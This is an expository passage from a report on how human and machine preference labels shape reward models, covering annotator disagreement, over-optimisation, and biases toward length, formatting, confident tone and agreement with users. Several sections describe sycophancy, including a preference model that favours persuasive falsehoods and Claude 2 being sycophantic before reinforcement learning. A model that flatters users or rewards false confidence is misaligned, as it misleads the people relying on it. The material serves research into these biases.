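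Monte Carlo labels are hard to apply to full proofs, which often have no final answer to check. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels for written proofs on Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. That could remove most doubt about whether a formal step is valid, but a label may still be wrong if the formal version doesn't match what the written step means.

Human experts are still the main source of test labels for the hardest problems. Most annotators for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended problems at the limit of what models could solve, had advanced degrees in mathematics. They worked with official solutions, and each annotation went through three rounds of human review. The labelling took more than 500 hours.

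## Chat preferences: noisy choices between two answers

Unlike most mathematics problems, a request for a gift idea or a funny poem has no single right answer, so developers usually show annotators two answers and ask which is better. OpenAI used such choices to train models to write summaries in 2020 and to follow instructions in InstructGPT in 2022, and other chatbot developers adopted the method. A single choice contains very little information because it doesn't include the reason, which might be a factual error, a dislike of bullet points or an accidental click.

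### How annotators choose, and how often they agree

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a fairly typical project. The researchers hired crowd workers to compare pairs of answers that a small language model had written to 10,000 instructions. They tested 34 candidates on 25 pairs where most of the researchers agreed, and kept the 16 who matched the researchers' majority verdict more than 70% of the time. The guidelines mentioned helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, but left the decision to workers' own judgement and preference. Workers earned 25 cents per pair and were expected to spend about a minute on each. They could call an answer "better" or "slightly better", but training used only which answer they preferred.

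Even after this selection, one worker's choice matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time, and a coin would manage 50%.

Annotators in other projects also often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and 0.389 for preferences they derived from the individual HelpSteer2 ratings. The raw choices in HelpSteer2-Preference had a kappa of 0.489. The filtering by Wang and colleagues described earlier raised this to 0.878 without changing any annotator's choices.

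Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on such labels, using Llama 3 8B as the base, and tested them against every annotator's label. The standard Bradley-Terry models matched 65% to 66% of labels on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. Two much larger reward models did no better on MultiPref. When annotators disagree about which answer is better, no judge can match all their labels, so some of these mismatches are unavoidable.

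### Error or taste

More careful annotators would remove disagreement that comes from error, but not disagreement that comes from taste. To find out which is more common, Zhang and colleagues collected pairs on which annotators had preferred different answers, leaving out those where nobody felt strongly. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read a sample of them and assigned each pair one or more causes of disagreement. The table shows the main causes.

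| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

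One unclear request told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and both answers followed reasonable readings of it. In one, the chatbot introduced itself as a server in ordinary prose, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' errors. Taste probably does matter a great deal, but the table doesn't show how much. The last row counts pairs in which an answer contains a mistake. Some annotators may have missed the mistake for lack of expertise, and others may have noticed it but minded it less. The table has no row for careless clicks. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so a reader looking for a reason can explain almost any random choice as a preference for brevity. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under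 0.6. Asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again would be a better test, since they should mostly repeat the choices that reflect their tastes but not their slips.

Standard reward models score two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagree about which is better as when they agree. One regression model trained on HelpSteer2 scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when annotators had strong preferences in both directions.

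A more formal test is whether a model gives a smaller score gap to a strongly divided pair than to a pair on which annotators agreed. The standard models did so 40% to 49% of the time, whether they were trained on the majority verdict or on every annotator's label, while guessing would succeed half the time. In theory, a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited labels would give both answers in an evenly divided pair the same score, but roughly 10,000 pairs were evidently not enough. Strongly divided pairs may also tend to contain very different answers, such as a refusal and a full reply, which a model can easily score far apart.

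Zhang and colleagues got better results by having the model predict a mean and a variance for each answer's reward instead of a single number. This model recognised pairs that divided annotators 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted annotators' choices as accurately as before. The individual labels therefore contain some information that is lost in a majority vote, though the model recovered only a little of it.

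Prompted judges are just as decisive. One named a winner in 74% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73% of the unanimous ones. Zhang and colleagues also used a reward model of the new kind to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a chat benchmark scored by a prompted judge. In 21 prompts the disagreement was about whether to refuse, and the benchmark's judge always favoured the answer that complied. A model that followed a stricter refusal policy would therefore lose points for refusing.

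### What noise does once a judge picks the winners

A judge's errors on a few unusual answers do little harm when it scores only typical ones, but they matter more when developers use its scores to select answers or train a model. At first, people prefer the answers with higher scores. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising but people like the answers less, which researchers call over-optimisation.

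The harder developers search for high-scoring answers, the more likely they are to select ones the judge has overrated. Suppose one answer in 500 is strange and bad, but the judge greatly overrates it. If the judge picks the best of 16 answers, the chance that they include such an answer is 3%. With 1,024 answers the chance is 87%, and the judge will usually pick it.

Dubois and colleagues saw over-optimisation in models trained on their crowd workers' choices, then tried to reproduce it with simulated annotators. A single GPT-4 prompt, which labelled very consistently, did not reproduce it. A pool of 13 different prompts did, but only when the researchers also flipped a quarter of the choices at random.

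The researchers tested the effects of multiple annotators and flipped labels separately. With 13 annotators and no flips, answers kept improving as the judge chose from larger samples. Over-optimisation appeared with one GPT-4 annotator and flips. It was strongest with 13 annotators and flips together, but the flips accounted for most of it. The researchers also compared judges trained with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels flipped. Over-optimisation first appeared at 25% and generally got worse as the share rose.

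With unlimited labels, random errors would not change a judge's ranking, but this judge had only about 10,000 pairs, and rare kinds of answer would have appeared in only a handful. If three training pairs contain the strange answer and each label has a 25% chance of being flipped, there is a 16% chance that at least two of the labels will wrongly mark it as better. Across thousands of rare features, the judge will misjudge some, and a search through 1,024 answers tends to find answers with those features.

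The flips in this experiment were artificial, and the annotators who evaluated its results were also simulated. Results with human evaluators were more complicated. Dubois and colleagues trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning on three sets of labels, and crowd workers compared the resulting models' answers with those of OpenAI's Davinci003.

| Source of the preference labels | Share of comparisons won |
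|---|---|
| No preference training | 44% |
| Simulated pool with 25% flips | 43% |
| One consistent GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Crowd workers | 55% |

Training on the flipped labels did not improve the model. But the crowd workers' labels were also noisy, with a single label differing from the majority about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Training on the crowd workers' labels still produced the best model, because GPT-4's more consistent labels followed a slightly different standard from the one the human evaluators applied. The evaluators were the same kind of crowd workers as the annotators, so the two groups may have shared tastes that other people don't have.

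### Specialists who labelled different questions

Hiring annotators who know the subject seems an obvious remedy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* is a large open dataset built this way, with 40,476 pairs of answers and over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different parts of it. They tested the resulting models on RM-Bench, where many wrong answers differ from the right ones by a small inserted error, and on JudgeBench, which pairs correct with incorrect answers to difficult questions.

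| Training pairs | Annotators | RM-Bench: all / code | JudgeBench: all / code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,638 general | No specialist requirement | 77.1% / 63.1% | 69.7% / 59.5% |
| 4,918 science and maths | Relevant degree | 78.4% / 68.5% | 68.9% / 66.7% |
| 8,857 code | Software engineering experience | 73.5% / 65.5% | 72.0% / 54.8% |
| All three | | 79.9% / 69.3% | 73.7% / 66.7% |

On both benchmarks, the judge trained on science labels was better at judging code than the judge trained on software engineers' labels. Wang and colleagues think their instructions caused this. They told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmarks count only whether the program works. An expert following such instructions can reasonably prefer a readable program with a small bug, and a judge will learn that preference. The coding part of JudgeBench is also small.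 Its scores are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests 42 pairs, so the judge trained on the engineers' labels probably got only five fewer right than the science judge.

The science judge roughly matched the general one with about a quarter as many pairs. Better labels might explain this, but the science prompts were also different and may have been more useful for these tests.

### Annotators' reasons

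Annotators for both Nvidia preference datasets also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Wang and colleagues found that training a model on these reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference did not improve its RewardBench score, although a reason should be far more informative than the choice alone because it can name the mistake or the missing detail. A model trained to write an annotator's reason and then the verdict scored 88.1%, while the same model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%.

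Using up to three annotators' reasons for each pair did improve the score, which was 86.1% with only one reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 pairs and that annotators wrote free-form reasons, so more structured ones might work better.

A model's own reasons may be more useful. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a judge that writes a critique before it scores. Trained on the whole dataset, this judge reached 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, while a conventional reward model reached 78.5% and 68.9%. The critique-writing judge also started from a different model that was better at reasoning, which probably explains some of the gain.

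People may not be able to put everything they like into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million human judgements of creative texts. A model trained directly on the judgements matched people's preferences more closely than written criteria did, and it often disagreed with those criteria. They also found that putting a preference into words shifts it away from its unspoken part. If that holds for ordinary chat answers, asking annotators to explain their choices could change the labels as well as add detail to them.

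### Ratings and choices on the same answers

Judges trained on choices between HelpSteer2 answers scored almost as well as those trained on ratings of the same answers, at 92.7% and 93.0%. Wang and colleagues did slightly better, at 93.7%, by training a model first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the choices, weighted by strength of preference. Without the weighting, the second stage did not improve on the 93.0% from ratings alone. The same annotators gave the ratings and made the choices, so the gain, if it is real, comes from recording more of what they thought.

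Differences this small can easily depend on who labelled the test. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, Wang and colleagues' best model scored 85.7%, against 91.4% for a rival reward model. Some of the benchmark's correct verdicts came from people and others from GPT-4. The gap was at most 2.2 points on the parts with human verdicts, but between 10.8 and 19.2 points on the parts with GPT-4 verdicts. The rival's training data included judgements by GPT-4, so it had probably learned to reproduce them, which would have raised its score on those parts.

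### A few human labels guiding millions of machine labels

When there are tens of millions of pairs, too many for people to label, people can still correct the models that label them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million pairs from public sources. In the first stage, people carefully labelled a small set, and the team tested a reward model on it. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the system looked for up to eight similar pairs elsewhere in the collection, and language models labelled these with related human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

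The second stage was automated. The system kept a pair if the reward model's prediction matched the existing label, and had language models relabel many of the others. In the end, 26 million pairs remained. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

The quality of the preference pairs mattered more than their number. In tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs left the reward model no better than when it started, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. Training on 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the total, was enough to beat the previous best open model.

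The team reversed the labels on pairs that the system had rejected, and adding these pairs raised the final average from 85.8% to 88.6%. Most of the original labels were therefore probably wrong, and collecting more labels from the same sources would not have averaged the errors away. But the filter relies heavily on agreement between models that learned from similar data, so a mistake they all share can pass through it.

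Liu and colleagues also ran controlled tests on a single round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with showing them none.

Another test kept the annotators the same and changed what they had to work with.

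| What the annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 |

Each condition used different pairs, and the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points in an earlier check, which could explain the first gain of 0.4. The last gain is much too large to be explained by differences between the sets. The same people produced far more useful labels when they had to look up facts and run code. Of these projects, this one comes closest to a controlled experiment on annotators, but it varied their tools and information, not their expertise. It suggests that a developer could try better tools before paying for specialists.

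### Finding the users who pay attention

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted, while a hired annotator has to guess, but they have no particular reason to read both answers carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate each user's attentiveness from their choices alone. The two answers must come from different models, A and B, with A usually better:

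$$P(\text{user picks } A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. This is the earlier formula for independent errors, rewritten with η = 1 − 2*e*, so a user with η = 0.5 gives the wrong label a quarter of the time.

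If μ is 0.74, a user with an η of 0.98 will pick A about 37 times in 50, and a user with an η of 0.2 about 27 times. Chance typically moves these counts by three or four, so 50 choices are enough to tell most careful users from most careless ones.

Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. They simulated careful choices with a reward model and careless ones with coin tosses. They trained a language model directly on the choices, with and without the 20% of users who seemed least attentive. Removing those users raised its win rate over the untrained version from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 58% to 64% in another. With other prompts, the gains were six points and one point. When both answers came from the same model, attentive and careless users could not be told apart, and filtering did not help.

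Real users differ in taste, unlike the simulated ones. Someone who reads carefully and prefers model B's shorter answers will pick A less often than others, so the formula will rate that person as careless. In a dataset like MultiPref, where length is the most common apparent cause of disagreement, filtering out such users could remove a minority taste along with the random clicks. Cai and Li assume in their experiments that μ is the same for everyone, and suggest grouping similar users where it isn't.

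The filter also can't detect a lack of expertise. A careful user who believes a popular misconception will still pick the better model most of the time, and so will pass. None of these projects varies expertise while holding everything else fixed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* changed the prompts and some instructions along with the annotators, Liu and colleagues changed the tools, and Cai and Li changed only how careful the simulated users were.

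### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also learn patterns that come from how a preference dataset was put together. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small model separately on 25 overlapping parts of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the parts and absent from the other five. If the model gives a user's choice a probability of 0.9 after training on that pair and 0.4 otherwise, the difference of 0.5 measures how far it has memorised the pair.

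In the first dataset, PRISM, about 1,400 people compared answers from 21 language models. Apart from how strongly people felt, the best predictor of memorisation was which model had written each answer. The reward model had learned to recognise the style of models that people usually liked. When one of those models gave the worse answer, the reward model tended to get the pair wrong unless it had memorised the pair during training. This shortcut would raise its score on a test with the same 21 models, but could cause errors on answers from a new one.

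In the second dataset, one model wrote all the answers to each prompt, so the reward model could not use this shortcut. It did much worse on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of them joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators added to include more such people. Verhoeven and colleagues regard this result as an artefact of how the data was collected. They found no difference in English proficiency or choice of topics between this group and the others. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the reward model may instead have failed to learn a real difference in what these people prefer.

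The reward models also mostly memorised pairs on which people had a strong preference. Ideally, they would learn general rules for these easy cases and memorise the close calls. The Bradley-Terry loss may encourage this behaviour, because it keeps falling as the model widens the gap between two answers it already ranks correctly. Widening that gap from two points to four lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. Training on PRISM also used the strength of each preference, which could have added to the effect, but the pattern was the same in the second dataset, where training did not use that information.

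These results are associations, and the estimates are noisy because only five runs left out any given pair. The main experiments used a model with a billion parameters, but a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on answers from language models and choices from user groups that were absent from the training data.

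## Length, formatting and flattery: where a judge's biases come from

Reward models often give higher scores to answers that are long, neatly formatted or flattering, even when the content is no better. A judge can learn this bias from annotators' choices, but the bias can also arise when annotators don't care about the feature, or before the judge is trained on any labels.

Suppose a judge scores a bulleted explanation of the Moon's phases higher than the same explanation in prose. The table gives three possible sources of this bias and an experiment that would detect each one.

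| Source | How the bias arises | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' own preference | Annotators like bullet points and choose answers that have them | Show people two answers that differ only in the bullet points |
| Accidental correlation | Annotators ignore bullet points, but the better answers in the training data happened to have them | Keep the base model, change how often bulleted answers win in the training data, and retrain |
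| Base model | The language model already favoured bullet points before it learned to judge | Train different base models on the same labels |

Formatting can correlate quite strongly with annotators' preferences by accident. Suppose that each training pair compares a strong chatbot's answer with a weaker chatbot's, and that in some pairs only one answer has bullet points. If the strong chatbot wrote the bulleted answer in 80% of those pairs, and annotators prefer its answers 70% of the time, bulleted answers win 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. A judge will treat bullet points as a sign of quality unless it can assess the content perfectly.

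### Mistakes hidden by a confident tone

Some biases begin with annotators. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors from annotators. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, following hidden instructions that asked for a cautious tone, asked for an authoritative tone, or did not mention tone. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of roughly 50 to 60 answers in each style themselves.

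| Tone of the answers | Share with a factual error, according to crowd workers | Share with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in authoritative ones. The researchers' samples are too small to show that authoritative answers contained more errors, but the gap between the two groups of annotators is much too large to be chance. It is a clear case of shared error, because the same authoritative tone misled most of the workers.

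The workers also showed the halo effect known from essay marking. When an answer appeared under the wrong question, they marked more factual errors in it, although its facts had not changed.

Answers that sounded more assertive also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, since good answers may simply sound more confident. They didn't train a judge on these labels, so the study shows only what a judge could learn from annotators.

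### Flattery in preference data

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic that records which of two answers crowd workers chose. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices when the other 22 stayed the same.

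Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. A regression controls only for the features it includes, so this is weaker evidence than a test that changes only one feature.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they showed crowd workers two replies to a user who believed it. One reply agreed persuasively, and the other corrected the user and explained why the belief was wrong. Workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

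These workers had no reason to feel flattered, because the misconception was someone else's. They also had no internet access. When they chose the reply that agreed with it, they probably did so because they didn't know the reply was wrong. A lack of expertise can therefore produce labels that look like a preference for flattery.

The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a persuasive falsehood to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It did better when the correction included an explanation, but still preferred the falsehood for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The test was deliberately difficult, since each false reply was the best of 4,096 according to a similar preference model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so the preference model can't have been the only cause of its sycophancy.

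Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreeing with a user is often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, using HH-RLHF and two other sets of human choices. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

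| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a judge could still learn from such data to reward agreement in general. If most users' claims are valid, agreeable answers will usually win for good reasons, and the judge may learn the accidental correlation between agreeing and winning. More careful annotators would not remove that correlation.

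Unlike the annotators for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. These voters are real users judging replies to their own messages, so they may have enjoyed being told they were right. HH-RLHF's crowd workers only acted as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a study of diverse values. The same kind of answer can therefore win or lose depending on who is choosing and what role they have.

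### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test of what annotators themselves prefer is to change one feature of an answer and leave the rest unchanged. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) did this for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each.

GPT-4o first wrote an ordinary answer, then rewrote it to add the feature, for instance by making it longer. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, because rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, such as smoothing its style, and these changes should affect both rewrites about equally. The method is imperfect because one prompt for adding vagueness asked for an overview that touched on many aspects of the topic, which changes the content as well as the style.

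Three people compared the versions of each answer, and the majority decided. Crowd workers made the comparisons for four of the features, and the researchers made them for vagueness because the questions were technical. The judges were four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. The table shows their average results, including the effect of later retraining.

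| Feature | Reward models chose the version with it | People chose the version with it | Change in reward models' choices after retraining | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 points | −3.4 points |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | −10.0 points | +4.7 points |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 points | −17.0 points |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | −7.9 points | +3.8 points |
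| Vagueness | About 61% | Far less often | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |

People seem to favor structured answers as much as the reward models do. But people mostly rejected answers with extra length, jargon or vagueness, so human preference can't explain why the judges chose such answers so often.

Sycophancy shows why average rates can mislead. The reward models and the people each chose the flattering version about half the time, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. The reward models matched people's overall rate of choosing flattery but were poor at predicting which flattering answers people would accept. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the three people often disagreed among themselves. Prompted judges had a much stronger bias, choosing the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

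### What the training labels can explain

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it had won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it had won 54.4% of the time.

The reward models' preference for jargon seems to come from an accidental correlation. People rejected jargon when nothing else differed, but in the training data it was slightly more common in winning answers, perhaps because knowledgeable answers tend to use technical terms. The models apparently learned a much stronger preference from this weak pattern. However, the people in the experiment did not annotate the Skywork data, and its annotators may have had different tastes.

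The biases toward length and vagueness are harder to explain. The reward models favoured both features much more than people did in the experiment, yet the features correlated about as strongly with the training labels as with people's choices. A simple imbalance in the labels therefore doesn't account for the biases. The models may have learned from some other feature that accompanies long or vague answers, or the preference may come from their base models.

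For the retraining, the researchers took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They kept the winner the same, so a jargon-filled answer, for example, lost to a plain one. Training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature was enough to produce the changes in the table, and it barely lowered RewardBench scores.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are statistically clear. Disagreement may have risen slightly for structure and sycophancy. That would make sense, because the reward models did not favour these features more than people did, and retraining made them favour the features less often than people do. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used similar examples to make three other reward models less sensitive to superficial cues.

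Successful retraining doesn't reveal where a bias came from. Enough counterexamples could also overcome a preference that began in the base model.

### How little data it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran the opposite experiment by deliberately adding a bias to the training data. They started from UltraFeedback, a large set of answers scored by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, and labelled the formatted answer as better. They tested each resulting reward model on 200 new pairs that also differed only in formatting.

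| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The base dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the formatted examples were removed, so 0.14% is roughly 100 pairs and 0.70% roughly 500. So few pairs can have a large effect because only the formatting could explain their labels, and no other examples contradict them. In ordinary data, the winning answer usually differs from the losing one in many ways, so a judge is less likely to learn a preference for the formatting. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny imbalance can create a bias, but not that this happened in any existing reward model.

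In the first row, the reward model chose the bold version 57.5% of the time, even though its preference data contained no bold text. With 200 pairs, this is only just distinguishable from chance, but if the preference is real, it must have come from somewhere other than formatted training pairs. The base model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, uses a lot of bold text in its own answers.

Zhang and colleagues also measured formatting in natural preference data. In a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold text. In answers that GPT-4 had judged, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Better chatbots may use more bold text, so these figures alone don't show that the bold text affected the judgments. The evidence is better for GPT-4, which chose the bold version in 89.5% of pairs that were otherwise identical. The researchers did not give people the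 same test.

Removing all the formatted examples discarded 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. A better method trained the model to give two scores, one for quality and one that absorbed the effect of formatting, and then used only the quality score. This reduced the win rates for bold text and lists from about 90% to 50.5% and 53.0% respectively, with little loss of accuracy. Leaving the bias alone is risky because chatbots can over-optimise for it. Those trained with the biased judges used more bold text and lists than before.

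### The same labels on different base models

Altering answers or labels cannot show which of a judge's biases come from its base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested for these inherited biases in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer.

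One comparison of judges' scores used two groups of words from psychology. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". Llama-based judges ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based judges did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just familiar words.

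The difference is moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma judges. For the Llama judges, communion words still outnumbered agency words, 3.7 to 2.3.

These ten reward models had also learned from different preference data, which could have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own judges from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical labels and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two judges narrowed until about a third of the way through training, but never closed.

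The gap shrank as the training data grew from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. But judges built on Qwen models still differed from both the others after 100,000 pairs. Two existing judges trained on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

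Llama and Gemma already had the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words before their developers trained them to follow instructions, so the annotators of the preference data can't have caused it. At most, they provided too few labels to remove it.

However, one-word answers about values differ greatly from ordinary grading. There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing is, and the preference data probably contained few relevant examples. Labels may have more influence on features that appear in nearly every pair, such as length, but the study didn't test length or formatting.

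### Biases in current reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now choose their training data to avoid it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examines the length bias that remains in five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series described earlier, one is a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is an older model based on DeBERTa.

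Researchers tested for length bias by giving each judge a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct answer that was either concise or padded to almost three times the length. The older judge did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer judges did worse with padding, because they penalised length enough to choose some wrong answers over long correct ones. Any preference annotators have for long answers can't explain this bias against them. The researchers attribute it to developers overcorrecting the training data.

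All five judges also penalised answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, they preferred the one that sounded certain. This matches what Hosking and colleagues found in crowd workers, although the study did not trace the bias to any labels.

Some of these biases are cheap to remove. The correction works on **h**, the list of numbers from which a reward model calculates an answer's score. The researchers averaged these lists for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They scaled this direction to a length of 1, called it **p**, and removed it from every answer:

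$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If **h** were (3, 4) and length corresponded to the first number, **p** would be (1, 0) and the new list would be (0, 4). The judge then calculates its score without the length information. The method needs only a small set of examples and no retraining.

The method reduced the biases related to length and expressed doubt, and in several judges it also reduced a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. Correcting for length lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and correcting for doubt did not change it.

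Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each judge could answer correctly. The judges then chose the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement failed as a fix because it made the judges agree less with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Judges seem to use much of the same information for both kinds of agreement, which fits the finding that agreement in preference data is often appropriate.

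A weaker bias towards the writing styles of particular language models also seems too complex for this method. Such a bias could come from the training data, since Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models learned to recognise the language models that people usually liked.

The three Skywork judges allow another rough comparison of base models, because their developers trained them in the same way. The judge based on Llama 8B chose the user's wrong answer 31% of the time, compared with 24% for Qwen 8B and 43% for the much smaller Qwen 0.6B. The researchers tested each judge only on questions it could answer, so differences in the questions may explain part of the gap. But a judge's sycophancy apparently depends on the base model and its size, even when the labels are the same.

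### When to blame the annotators

A judge's bias toward a feature comes from its annotators if similar people choose responses with that feature when nothing else differs, if the bias changes when the annotators' labels change, and if the bias also appears in judges built on different base models. No study in this report tested all three conditions for any one feature.

The preference for structured answers has the strongest evidence of coming from the training labels. People chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did, the training labels show the same preference, and adding a few labels can create a bias towards lists. The penalty for expressing doubt may well come from the labels too, since confident answers mislead crowd workers and judges built on several base models share the bias. To test this, a developer could have annotators check every fact, train a second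 judge on the new labels, and see whether the penalty shrinks.

The evidence suggests that the jargon bias does not come from the annotators, and that the difference between agency and communion words comes from the base model. Sycophancy probably has several sources, and their importance depends on the dataset.

The source of a bias determines what a developer should pay for. If annotators reward confident mistakes, hiring people who can check facts may help. Those people would do little about an accidental correlation in the labels, because they would often choose the same winning answers, so the developer needs counterexamples. A bias from the base model calls for many more labels on the feature in question, or a different base model. If annotators find lists easier to read, the judge may have learned a preference its users share, and there may be nothing to fix.

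## Harm ratings: when the result depends on who labels

Companies use learned judges to decide which comments to remove and which requests a chatbot should refuse. People often disagree about whether a text is toxic or harmful, which can happen because one person made a mistake or because their values differ.

### Dialect and belief

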